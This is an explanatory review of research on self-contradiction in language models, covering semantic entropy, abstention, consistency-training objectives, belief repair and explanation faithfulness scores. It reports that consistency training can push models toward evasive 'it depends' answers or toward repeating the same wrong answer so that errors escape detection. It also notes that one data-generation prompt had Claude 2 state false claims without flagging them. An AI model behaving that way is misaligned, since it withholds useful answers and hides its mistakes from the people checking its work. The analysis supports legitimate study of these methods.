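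The grouping step can separate answers that belong together or combine answers that differ. In one case, it separated "1 October 1998" from "1998", so the method reported uncertainty where there was probably none. OATML (2024), the Oxford research group behind the method, describes in a blog post a case where the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The group estimates that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering once.

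Explanations are harder to compare than short answers because they make several claims, and two samples may simply mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had the same problem with biographies written by GPT-4, so they split 21 of them into 150 factual claims, had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Disagreement among these answers predicted false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely true.

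### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy depends only on how a model's answers are distributed, so it cannot distinguish consistently wrong answers from consistently right ones. A model that gives the same wrong answer 99% of the time will give it in all of ten samples about 90% of the time. *Semantic Energy* (2025) illustrates this with a model that is strong in one subject and weak in another. It gives five matching answers to a question on each, and semantic entropy is zero for both questions, even though all five answers in the weak subject are wrong.

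Farquhar acknowledges the limitation in the University of Oxford's announcement, *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence* (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Comparing a model's explanations does not necessarily reveal a wrong answer. A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia can give that answer every time, explain it the same way, and correctly infer from this that the capital is on the coast. A check finds a contradiction only if it covers a conflicting fact the model has also learned, such as that Australia's parliament sits in Canberra.

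A stable bias, like that of the lender that decides by postcode, can be just as hard to detect. Reversing a comparison can expose a bias towards answering yes, but repeating the original question would not.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how these repeated errors affect detection. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and sampled 15 more. If the first answer was wrong and all 16 had the same meaning, they called the error self-consistent. They tested four kinds of detector on these errors and on errors that varied between samples, using four open models and two sets of quiz questions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores.

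| Detector | Errors that repeat | Errors that vary |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe of the model's internal state | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same probe, plus a second model's internal state | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

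A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise errors from the numbers inside a model. For the scores in the table, the researchers trained the probe on one set of questions and tested it on the other.

Semantic entropy does so badly on these errors largely because the researchers chose errors that the model repeated consistently across samples. Some right answers vary between samples, so semantic entropy rates them as more likely to be wrong than the repeated errors, and its score can fall below 0.5. The poorer performance of the other detectors is more informative, because they do not compare repeated answers.

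Tan and colleagues also found that larger models made far fewer varying errors, while repeated errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this continues, contradictions will reveal a shrinking share of a model's mistakes. Suppose a small model makes 300 varying errors and 100 repeated ones, and a larger model makes 100 of each. The larger model is more accurate, but repeated sampling can expose at most half of its errors, compared with three quarters of the small model's.

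A different model may help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. This may be why adding a second model's internal state improved the probe. The detector tests used models with only 7 to 14 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems. However, a repeated answer gives zero semantic entropy at any model size.

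Models make some errors consistently under one wording of a question but not under another. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) chose questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then put them in a new context, such as a child asking for help with a school project. Some of the answers became wrong, and in 10% to 40% of these cases the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. They measured certainty in three ways, one of which was semantic entropy. *HACK* (2025) reports a similar range of 9% to 43%. Repeating the altered prompt might never reveal such an error, but comparing the answer with the model's answer to the original question would reveal it.

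*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "semantic illusion" for an error that disappears on at least one rewording and "confabulation" for one that the model makes on every wording. Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense. Checks based on rewording miss errors that persist on every wording. This may explain why Raj and colleagues (2023, cited by Paleka and colleagues) found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions.

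### Using disagreement to decline an answer

A system can use disagreement between its explanations to decide when to decline to answer, but it must first turn that disagreement into a score. *Cycles of Thought* (2024) describes sampling several explanations for a question, giving more weight to those that fit the question logically, and calculating how strongly they support each possible answer. An answer gets high confidence if plausible explanations lead to it and few lead elsewhere. *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations* (2025) breaks each explanation into steps and measures how the structure of the reasoning varies across samples. A system could decline to answer when confidence fell below a chosen threshold or when variation rose above one.

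Both methods could mistake harmless variety for a sign of error, since a question may have several valid explanations, just as a coding problem may have several correct programs. Like semantic entropy, they can also miss consistent errors, because a model that has learned something false can produce the same faulty explanation every time.

*Solving versus Verifying* (2026) describes a system for tax questions in which one model call solves the problem while a second checks for contradictions. The system abstains if the check finds one. This recovered abstention rates of 70% to 83% and lowered accuracy on clean questions by 0 to 5.1 percentage points. The check runs in parallel with the solver, so it presumably does not compare the solver's explanations. The result supports using contradictions to trigger abstention, but it is only indirect evidence about disagreement between explanations.

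A model may also cite a contradiction as its reason for abstaining. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) analyses 44 abstentions by models trained with penalties for wrong answers. In 59% of them, the model cited time or effort, and in 14% it reported an impasse, such as a contradiction in its reasoning. The paper considers abstentions at an impasse better calibrated, but it found a similar mix of reasons whether abstaining had avoided an error or had given up a question that models trained with lower penalties often answered correctly. About six reported impasses are too few to show that they are a better guide to when a model should abstain.

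Developers can set a disagreement threshold above which an existing model abstains, or they can train the model to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) finds that the apparent advantage of training comes largely from better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. A threshold also leaves the model unchanged, so the measured relationship between disagreement and error should still hold on similar questions.

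### Why training can break the link

Contradictions predict errors in a model that has not been trained against them partly because both can come from uncertainty. A model that does not know an answer may guess, and its guesses may differ. Training against contradictions can remove the disagreement without supplying the missing knowledge.

In the 1,000-answer example, a model could avoid contradicting itself on the 80 flagged errors by learning the right answers, which would raise accuracy from 80% to 88%. It could also settle on one wrong answer to each question and repeat it, which would leave accuracy at 80%. A reward for consistency alone would be the same in both cases.

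The signal can become less useful even if the remaining flags are as precise as before. Suppose training removes three quarters of the contradictions from right and wrong answers alike, without changing any answer. The check now flags 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones, so a flagged answer still has a 50% chance of being wrong. But 180 of the 200 errors are now unflagged, and rejecting the flagged answers raises accuracy among the rest to only 81.3%, compared with 85.7% before training.

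Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their consistency measures could learn to satisfy them without forecasting better. They suggest training against an adversary that keeps generating new checks, chosen because the model is likely to do badly on them. This would make it harder to overfit a fixed set of rules, but a false belief that is consistent with everything else the model has learned could still pass every check.

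## Filtering out contradictions and fine-tuning on consistent examples

Ordinary training usually judges a model's outputs one at a time, so it does not compare the model's answer about sparrows with its answer about penguins. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes an additional objective that scores related outputs together, and argues that many existing training methods are special cases of this objective.

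### Scoring related outputs

The main component is a consistency function, written φ (phi). It applies a rule of the form "if the inputs are related in this way, the outputs must be related in that way":

φ = 0 if the outputs obey the rule, and −1 if they break it

The rule for a comparison and its reverse is that one answer must be yes and the other no. Because a model's outputs vary between runs, training uses the average of φ over many samples. A model that breaks the rule in 44% of sampled pairs scores −0.44, and the best possible score is 0.

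The rule must be chosen carefully. In one example, Pres and colleagues require a model to give opposite verdicts on two contradictory statements. This works in their case because the model has just learned that one of the statements is true, but it would fail as a general rule. "The dog is a Husky" and "the dog is a Labrador" contradict each other, but both are false if the dog is a poodle, and φ would then penalise a model for correctly rejecting both.

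One objection is that this approach only moves the difficulty from correcting the model to writing φ. Pres and colleagues reply that judging whether two responses are consistent is much easier than producing consistent responses, so a language model can act as the judge. This is convincing for yes-or-no answers, which judge models read almost perfectly, but less so for explanations. When Arcuschin and colleagues' judge reported a switch of argument, it was wrong about two thirds of the time.

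### Three forms of the objective

Pres and colleagues describe three ways to combine φ with the ordinary training objective, written as L in the table. L might be the probability of the correct example answers, and the goal of training is to make it as large as possible.

| Form | What training maximises | Usual method |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | L, allowing only models whose average φ is 0 | Discard contradictory outputs when answering |
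| Soft constraint | L + λ × average φ | Reinforcement learning with φ as the reward |
| Nearest consistent distribution | L − the smallest KL(q ‖ p) for any consistent q | Sample outputs, discard contradictory ones and fine-tune on the rest |

λ (lambda) sets how much consistency counts relative to the ordinary objective. In the third form, p is the model's current distribution of outputs and q is a distribution with no contradictions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

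The table corrects two apparent errors in the published formulas. As published, the hard constraint omits "= 0", and the third formula adds the KL term instead of subtracting it, which would reward the model for moving away from consistency. The corrections match the paper's appendix, which describes discarding outputs that violate φ = 0 and making the KL term small.

The third form is simple in practice because the samples left after filtering already follow the nearest consistent distribution. Suppose a model answers yes to a comparison 80% of the time and yes to its reverse 40% of the time. If it answers the two questions independently, 44% of the pairs will be contradictory (32% yes to both and 12% no to both). Discarding these leaves the pairs answered yes then no (48% of the original total) and no then yes (8%). A model that learned to reproduce the remaining answers would say yes to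 the first question 86% of the time and to the second 14% of the time.

The model would still contradict itself in 24% of pairs, because it would still answer the two questions separately. A second round of filtering and fine-tuning would reduce that rate to about 5%. Pres and colleagues report that most earlier work used a single round, and they suggest repeating the process.

The filter strengthens whichever consistent pair of answers the model already favours, so its effect on accuracy depends on whether that pair is correct. If the correct answers are yes and then no, the first round raises average accuracy on the two questions from 70% to 86%. If they are no and then yes, it lowers average accuracy from 30% to 14%.

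### Why the ordinary objective must stay

A model that replied "it depends" to every question would never contradict itself, so φ would give it a perfect score. Pres and colleagues warn that consistency training could make models overly cautious in this way. They suggest either training for consistency alongside the ordinary objectives, which reward helpful and specific answers, or adding consistency training afterwards with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) trains a model that answers from retrieved documents and uses a KL penalty to keep it from collapsing into trivial but consistent outputs.

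Even with the ordinary objective in place, too large a λ can make training reward vague answers. Suppose definite answers score 0.8 on the ordinary objective and contradict each other in 20% of pairs, while vague answers score 0.3 and never contradict each other. The combined score is 0.8 − 0.2λ for definite answers and 0.3 for vague ones, so training will favour vague answers when λ is above 2.5.

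The two safeguards also protect against different problems. An ordinary objective that uses correct answers can teach the model which side of a contradiction to keep. A penalty for moving away from the original model discourages evasive answers but preserves the model's false beliefs along with its true ones. According to Pres and colleagues, consistency training doesn't need to teach a model new behaviour, because it only constrains what the model can already do. This makes training easier but also means φ alone cannot supply a fact the model lacks.

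They leave open whether consistency training could make a model too rigid on tasks where the answer should depend on the context.

### Rejecting contradictory answers

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights in small steps and cannot easily enforce a hard constraint, so developers usually enforce hard constraints when the model answers. The simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws a set of related answers and, if φ is −1, discards it and draws another. In the example with 44% contradictory pairs, this would take an average of 1.8 attempts. If no set passes within a fixed number of attempts, the system can abstain, which raises accuracy but loses some right answers, as already described for rejecting flagged answers.

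Rejection sampling leaves the model unchanged, so every new question requires the same checks. It also uses no information about which consistent set of answers is correct. In the example, it would return "yes" followed by "no" in 86% of cases, whether or not those answers were right.

### Repairing a set of beliefs

A system can also keep the model's answers and change as few of them as necessary to remove the contradictions. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models with Rationality*, built an early system of this kind, called REFLEX. They count a model as believing a statement if it answers yes when asked whether the statement is true. REFLEX answers multiple-choice questions in four steps:

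1. Turn each option into a statement, such as "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth".
2. Ask the model for premises that would imply each statement, then for premises that would imply those, down to a fixed depth. Add the negation of each statement.
3. Ask the model whether it believes each statement and whether each set of premises implies its conclusion, and record its confidence.
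4. Use a solver to label every statement true or false at the lowest total cost. Overruling a belief or breaking a rule costs more when the model is more confident in it.

The model initially rated both "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth" as true, with higher confidence in the second. After comparing these statements with related ones, the solver rejected the one about spiders and chose the right answer.

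Kassner and colleagues tested REFLEX on three sets of science and reasoning questions. To measure consistency, they took the rules whose premises the system accepted and calculated the share whose conclusions it also accepted.

| Question set | Consistency, model alone | Consistency, REFLEX | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
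| OBQA | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

Consistency was almost bound to rise, because the solver is designed to reduce rule violations. Accuracy hardly changed. The largest gain, on OBQA, was 5 more correct answers out of 500 questions.

One of REFLEX's failures shows why the most coherent set of beliefs can be wrong. The question asked which type of water reservoir could always provide fresh water. The model correctly rejected river deltas, but it also held two false beliefs: that a river delta is a reservoir, and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. Together these imply that a delta could always provide fresh water, which contradicts the model's correct belief. If the model's confidence were 0.9 in each false belief and 0.6 in the correct one, the contradiction would be easiest to resolve by giving up the correct belief, because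 the model held it least confidently. REFLEX did reverse that belief.

Kassner and colleagues examined 50 questions that REFLEX got wrong and attributed about 30% of the errors to false beliefs that the solver did not correct. Another 30% came from missing rules. For example, REFLEX answered that a human cannot survive losing a lung because its set of beliefs included nothing about living with the other one. About 10% came from bad rules, such as one inferring that some people don't mind not breathing for an hour because some people don't mind not moving for an hour and breathing is a kind of movement.

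The underlying language model had 11 billion parameters and is long out of date, but a current model with a confident false belief could lead a solver to a wrong answer in the same way. One advantage of REFLEX over an ordinary explanation is that its final set of beliefs is a faithful account of how the whole system chose its answer, because the solver used those beliefs to choose. Kassner and colleagues do not claim that these beliefs are also a faithful account of the language model's internal reasoning.

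### Supplying the missing fact

Rejection and repair rely on what the model has already learned. KNOW, a method from Jang, Majumder and colleagues, instead adds outside information to the input. It looks up each thing mentioned in the input using ConceptNet, the database that their attack also used, and chooses one fact about it. It ranks the facts by their ConceptNet weight divided by the number of retrieved facts of the same type, so that common types do not crowd out rarer ones. It then adds the chosen facts to the end of the input as short sentences.

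KNOW can correct a contradiction when the right fact is available. The WT5-base model had explained one answer with "A dirt bike is a motorbike" and another with "A dirt bike is not a motorbike". After KNOW supplied the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, the model gave the correct explanation both times.

The chosen fact was often irrelevant. For a sentence about a family feeling ocean waves at their feet, the model generated one explanation that this implied they were at the beach, and then another that it implied they were not. KNOW supplied the fact that feet have fingerprints, which did not resolve the contradiction.

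Jang and colleagues report that the models with KNOW resisted the attack in 58% of the cases where it had previously succeeded. However, an average of 20% of the contradictions that the attack still found were new. The overall success rate of the attack fell in all four comparisons:

| Model | Task | Attack success without KNOW | Attack success with KNOW |
|---|---|---|---|
| WT5-base | Premise and hypothesis | 12.88% | 11.45% |
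| NILE | Premise and hypothesis | 3.13% | 2.42% |
| WT5-base | Commonsense questions | 0.95% | 0.84% |
| CAGE | Commonsense questions | 0.42% | 0.11% |

The attack success rate for WT5-base fell only slightly on the premise-and-hypothesis task, and the researchers do not mark the fall as statistically significant. It is also much smaller than would be expected from their headline averages. If the model had resisted 58% of the successful attacks, and 20% of the remaining contradictions had been new, the success rate would have fallen to about 6.8%. The results must therefore differ widely between models. The percentages for the commonsense questions again represent only a handful of contradictions.

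KNOW made the models more consistent without making their answers or explanations worse. WT5-base's accuracy on the premise-and-hypothesis task went from 90.6% to 90.9%, and people's ratings of its explanations rose from 0.76 to 0.80 out of 1. There was little sign that KNOW worked by giving the models the same facts that the attack used. Only 0.3% of the facts overlapped on the premise-and-hypothesis task, and none did on the commonsense questions.

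### Fine-tuning on consistent explanations

Chen, Singh and colleagues put consistency into the training data. Their method, explanation-consistency fine-tuning, starts with a question and an explanation, and uses language models to write further examples that agree with the explanation:

1. GPT-4 reads the question and explanation, and writes related questions that the explanation should answer.
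2. Claude 2, an early model from Anthropic, answers each new question using the original explanation. If the explanation does not settle the question, it answers "unknown".

The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA-2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, on the resulting questions, answers and explanations.

The prompt for the second step instructed Claude 2 to follow the original explanation even if its claims were wrong, and not to mention that it was doing so. In one worked example in the prompt, the original explanation was that Asian black bears are omnivores and that omnivores can use chopsticks. The example answer was that pigs can use chopsticks too, because they are omnivores. The answer reads as an ordinary statement of fact because it doesn't mention the original explanation.

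Chen, Singh and colleagues measured consistency with Chen, Zhong and colleagues' precision metric. They compared their model with one fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same sets of questions, without the additional examples. Both models were trained on the first four sets in the table, and the other seven were new to them.

| Question set | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, new method | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, new method |
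|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 76.0% | 83.8% | 73.1% | 74.4% |
| MedQA-Diff | 60.8% | 73.1% | 52.9% | 56.6% |
| MedQA-Sim | 62.0% | 65.0% | 53.1% | 55.1% |
| MedMCQA | 68.2% | 71.3% | 45.5% | 49.2% |
| **Average, trained** | **66.7%** | **73.3%** | **56.1%** | **58.8%** |
| BoolQ | 72.2% | 75.1% | 56.1% | 62.9% |
| Natural Questions | 73.1% | 76.1% | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| MS-Marco | 79.0% | 81.7% | 60.0% | 68.7% |
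| OBQA | 77.4% | 80.3% | 78.9% | 74.9% |
| MMLU-Medical | 73.7% | 77.4% | 71.4% | 68.7% |
| PubMedQA | 79.5% | 84.0% | 59.3% | 61.1% |
| ARC-Easy | 77.5% | 80.7% | 79.2% | 76.3% |
| **Average, unseen** | **76.1%** | **79.4%** | **66.5%** | **68.8%** |

Consistency rose on every set. When the new questions were rewordings of the original, the method also raised average consistency on the unseen sets from 73.7% to 77.1%, though consistency on BoolQ fell from 73.9% to 72.3%.

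These gains are modest and depend on a noisy measure. Claude 2 took the place of the human reader, and on a sample of 100 questions it agreed with people 73.5% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (73.8%). Claude 2 had also written the training answers, so the fine-tuned model may have learned to match Claude 2's reading of an explanation in particular. Claude 2's agreement with people makes this less worrying but does not rule it out.

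The effect on accuracy is less clear. Accuracy rose on average but fell on the three unseen datasets where the ordinary model had been most accurate: OBQA, MMLU-Medical and ARC-Easy. Each of these scores has a standard error of about two percentage points, so none of the three falls is conclusive by itself.

Improved consistency may have contributed little to the accuracy gains. The new examples came from GPT-4 and Claude 2, both much stronger than LLaMA-2 13B, and could have passed on some of those models' knowledge. Chen, Singh and colleagues also had LLaMA-2 13B write its own training examples for StrategyQA. Consistency still improved by 4.4% relative to its starting level, but accuracy fell by 5.4%. One experiment on one set of questions cannot establish the cause, but we would expect this result if the stronger models had supplied the gain in accuracy.

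Gains in consistency were also uncorrelated with gains in accuracy (0.001). Calculating the correlation from the figures in the table gives almost the same value, so it appears to be based on only eleven sets of questions. Eleven sets are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result gives no reason to treat a gain in consistency as evidence of a gain in accuracy.

### What changed in the explanations

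Training improved consistency in two ways. When asked whether the television series *The Flash* would have a fourth season, the ordinary model's explanation was that the series had run for three seasons and that television shows are typically cancelled after three. None of its answers to related questions matched what this explanation implied. After consistency training, the model's explanation was that the network had renewed the series for a seventh season, and 74% of its related answers matched.

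The new explanation removes a false generalisation, but it also tells the reader less, because it implies nothing about other shows. Chen, Zhong and colleagues measure generality separately because a model could become more consistent by making narrower claims. Chen, Singh and colleagues checked for a related shortcut and found no significant correlation between consistency and the length of an explanation, though a long explanation can still be narrow.

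In the other case, the explanation stayed almost the same but the model's related answers changed. Asked whether the film *Age of Ultron* came after *Winter Soldier*, both models correctly cited the release dates of 2015 and 2014. Only 6% of the ordinary model's related answers matched this explanation, compared with 95% after consistency training. Because the explanation was true, making the answers match it was an improvement.

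Consistency rose by nearly 6%, relative to its starting level, on questions the model answered correctly, but by only about 1% on those it answered wrongly. The researchers suggest that the questions it got wrong were beyond its ability, and that it continued to invent conflicting explanations for them.

Training here mostly left the contradictions around wrong answers in place, though it could have hidden them, so they can still help users find errors. The correlation between consistency and accuracy on individual questions rose from 0.099 to 0.185, but it was still weak, and a user who relied on consistency to judge an answer would often be misled.

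These measurements don't show whether the explanations became more faithful. LLaMA-2 13B learned from explanations that Claude 2 wrote to fit a given text, and these need not resemble how LLaMA-2 reaches an answer.

### Making penguins fly

The penguin example shows how the method can go wrong. The first step produces the question "Can penguins fly?" To match the explanation about sparrows, the second step produces the false answer "all birds can fly so penguins can fly".

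The second step cannot correct the explanation about sparrows, because it treats that explanation as fixed. Claude 2 was instructed to follow false claims because, if it had answered from its own knowledge, it would have said that penguins cannot fly, and the training data would have contained the contradiction the method was meant to remove. A developer could avoid both problems by asking another model the question without showing it the explanation, and discarding the example if the answers differ. This would catch the penguin example, but not a false belief that both models share.

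If a model did learn the new example, not all three kinds of trust would be justified. A reader who had seen the explanation about sparrows could now predict the model's answer about penguins. The explanation might also become faithful, if the model started applying the rule to every bird. But the answer would be wrong, and the model might make the same mistake about ostriches and kiwis.

The error would also be harder to find, because neither repeating the question nor comparing the answer with the explanation about sparrows would reveal a conflict. Before training, the contradiction was a sign that the rule about birds was false.

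The experiments do not show that LLaMA-2 13B learned that penguins can fly. Average accuracy rose, so if the training data taught the model many false answers, other gains outweighed them. But the chopsticks example in the prompt shows that the method produces such answers by design whenever the original explanation is false, and neither step checks whether that explanation is true.

*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) later made it possible to choose which side of a contradiction to change. It uses reinforcement learning to make a model's explanations fit its behaviour, or its behaviour fit its explanations. In the penguin case, changing the explanation would be better, but φ gives both repairs the same score, so something other than φ has to determine the choice.

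Another extension compares different models. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) examines whether a chain of thought written by one model leads other models to the same answer. Other models might contradict the claim that all birds can fly, even if the model that learned it has become entirely consistent. But they might also follow the reasoning they were given, and then their agreement would not be evidence that it was correct.

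### Why accuracy sometimes improves

Other researchers have found that training a model only for consistency, without giving it correct answers, can make it more accurate. In the earlier filtering example, this happened when the model already favoured the right answer. Later studies suggest that this is often the case.

*Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) trains models to give matching answers in different languages. It finds that models are usually less certain when they are wrong. On a multilingual set of exam questions, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B had an average answer entropy of 0.41 on questions it answered correctly and 0.98 on those it answered incorrectly. So when training brings the languages into agreement, a confident answer in one language, which is usually right, tends to outweigh uncertain answers in others.

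*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* found that rewarding only consistency still improved accuracy on a set of trivia questions. It gives a similar explanation, that a model is more likely to repeat a correct answer across different wordings and documents than an invented one. The paper acknowledges that the method can also produce consistent wrong answers, but argues that these are preferable to inconsistent wrong ones. This is true for a user who mainly wants predictability, but inconsistent errors are more useful to someone who compares answers to find mistakes, because they can be noticed.

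The explanation also depends on the model being right when it is confident, which it was not in the repeated errors that Tan and colleagues reported. Smaller models may be particularly prone to such errors. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared models on reworded questions and found that consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.79 among models with 16 to 150 billion parameters, but −0.51 among those with up to 15 billion. The more consistent small models tended to be less accurate, possibly because their answers were insensitive to differences in the question.

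*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports another unfavourable relationship, in which models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes on medical questions. This held only when comparing different models, and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for differences between them (p = 0.66). The finding may help someone choosing between models, but it does not show that training a model to be more consistent would make it more vulnerable to mistakes.

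## Penalising explanations that do not support the answer

Checking whether an explanation supports the answer given with it takes less compute than comparing explanations across questions, because it needs only one output. This check would miss the faulty explanation about sparrows, which supports its own answer well enough, but it can detect an explanation that would fit the opposite answer equally well.

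*A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness* (Zhao and Daumé, 2025) gives an example from the detection of fake hotel reviews. GPT-4 cited a review's positive language both when it had to explain why the review was genuine and when it had to explain why the same review was fake.

### Measuring support for the answer

Zhao and Daumé measure support using the weight of evidence, an older statistical idea. It compares how likely the model is to write an explanation for its answer with how likely it is to write the same explanation for the opposite answer:

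weight of evidence = log [P(explanation | question, answer) ÷ P(explanation | question, opposite answer)]

The probability of a long text is hard to estimate and depends on the text's length, so the experiments use a rearranged version. By Bayes' rule, the two would be equal if the model's probabilities were perfectly coherent:

score = log [P(answer | question, explanation) ÷ P(opposite | question, explanation)] − log [P(answer | question) ÷ P(opposite | question)]

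The score is the change in the log odds of the answer when the model reads the explanation. Suppose a model gives "genuine" a probability of 80% from the review alone, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the explanation raises this to 90%, or 9 to 1, the score is 0.81 (using natural logarithms). If it lowers the probability to 60%, the score is −0.98, even though "genuine" is still more likely than not. Zhao and Daumé count a score above 2 as consistent and a score below 0 as inconsistent.

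The experiments used hotel and product reviews and three open models, each fine-tuned to tell genuine reviews from fake ones. The share of explanations that scored below 0 was 61.7% for Yi-1.5, 75.4% for Llama-2 and 85.6% for Mistral. The abstract reports "more than 62%", which slightly overstates the lowest figure.

Zhao and Daumé conclude that these explanations must also be unfaithful, because a faithful explanation cannot support both an answer and its opposite. However, the score does not directly test faithfulness. The model has already read the review, so an accurate report of the evidence it used might not change the odds. The fine-tuning also taught the models to classify reviews without an analysis between the review and the answer, and any extra text might make them less certain. A drop in certainty from 99% to 98% is enough for a score of −0.70. An explanation that includes evidence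 against the answer may also score worse than one that leaves it out, even if the model weighed the evidence on both sides.

The score also depends on the wording of the prompt. Estimated rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between three prompt formats ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6. Two formats would therefore rank a random pair of explanations in the same order about 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhao and Daumé call this relatively robust, but any single comparison is still quite noisy.

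### Training on the best and worst explanations

The researchers used the score to build pairs for direct preference optimisation. For each review, they sampled 80 explanations of the model's prediction and ranked them by score. They paired explanations from the top 10% with those from the bottom 10% for the hotel reviews, and used the top and bottom 5% for the product reviews.

Average scores rose by 1.8 to 6.6 points, which the paper reports as improvements of 43.1% to 292.3%. The percentages are hard to interpret because the scores can be negative. A change from −6 to −3 would be a 50% improvement, but the explanations would still count against the answer. Mistral's average on the hotel reviews stayed below zero after training. The best explanations it had sampled for each review averaged only −2.1, so it had few good examples to learn from.

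To test whether the explanations had also become more faithful, Zhao and Daumé trained a student model to imitate the original model, the teacher. They trained the student on only 10 or 20 reviews, with the teacher's predictions and explanations. The student then predicted the teacher's outputs on new reviews, without any explanations. The table gives the student's average F1 score, measured against the teacher's predictions.

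| Reviews | Model | Predictions only | With ordinary explanations | With explanations after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | Mistral | 55.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 |
| Hotel | Llama-2 | 59.6 | 58.3 | 63.4 |
| Hotel | Yi-1.5 | 63.0 | 66.0 | 70.9 |
| Product | Mistral | 83.2 | 85.2 | 86.7 |
| Product | Llama-2 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Product | Yi-1.5 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 85.2 |

Preference training improved the student's score by 1.5 to 9.7 points over ordinary explanations. This helps to address the concern that a model could score well on the measure by restating its answer, because the student already had the teacher's answers and would have learned nothing from restatements.

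The result is good evidence that the explanations became more useful for prediction, but weaker evidence about what caused the teacher's verdicts. The teachers were right about most reviews, with F1 scores of 93% to 94%. An explanation that named any real difference between genuine and fake reviews would therefore help a student imitate the teacher, even if the teacher had relied on a different one.

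### Comparing what influenced the answer and the explanation

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* estimates which words in the question influenced the model's answer and which influenced its explanation. Its main method, LIME, hides different combinations of words in 500 altered copies of the question and records how the probability of each output changes. This gives each word one importance score for the answer and another for the explanation. The paper measures consistency as the Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the words, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

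In one example, the words "sails" and "windy" most influenced a model's answer. Its best explanation, which described wind filling the sails, had a correlation of 0.25, compared with 0.08 for its worst, which focused on calm seas. However, the method does not check what an explanation claims, so a word could influence an explanation that never mentions it.

The researchers sampled five explanations for each question and used the best and worst as a pair for preference optimisation. On a set of commonsense questions, this raised the average correlation for Llama 3.1 8B from 0.182 to 0.206, while accuracy fell from 70.3% to 69.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best explanations alone lowered the correlation to 0.107, so the training apparently needed bad explanations as well as good ones.

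Training raised the average correlation for the smaller Llama 3.2 3B from 0.225 to 0.247 when the model explained its own answers, but only to 0.227 when it explained the untrained model's answers. A better match between answer and explanation can therefore come partly from a change in how the model answers.

The average correlations for correct and incorrect answers never differed by more than 0.011, so the measure is a poor indicator of whether an answer is right.

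More seriously, the gains largely disappeared when the researchers measured importance in another way. They compared LIME with a gradient-based method on 10,880 questions with five explanations each. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. The researchers call this moderate agreement, but two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often.

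A second measure of similarity also improved, which the paper takes as evidence that training did not merely exploit quirks of one method. But both measures use the same importance scores, so the second is not an independent check. It is hard to tell whether the trained explanations are more faithful without knowing which method best identifies what drove the answer.

### Rewarding consistency alongside correctness

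In reinforcement learning, developers can reward consistency directly. These studies usually use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several outputs for the same question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model produces four outputs, one for each combination of a correct or incorrect answer and a consistent or inconsistent explanation. One rule gives 1 point for a correct answer plus 0.5 if the explanation is consistent with it. Another gives 1 point only if the answer is correct and the explanation is consistent with it.

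| Output | Correct plus 0.5 if consistent | Compared with average | Both required | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and consistent | 1.5 | +0.75 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Right but inconsistent | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong but consistent | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Wrong and inconsistent | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |

Both rules give the highest reward in this group to the output with a right answer and a consistent explanation, but they treat the other three outputs differently. With the 0.5 bonus, a right answer with an inconsistent explanation still gets more reward than a wrong answer with a consistent one, though a bonus larger than 1 would reverse this. When the reward requires both correctness and consistency, a right answer with an inconsistent explanation gets no more than a wrong answer, so training makes it less likely.

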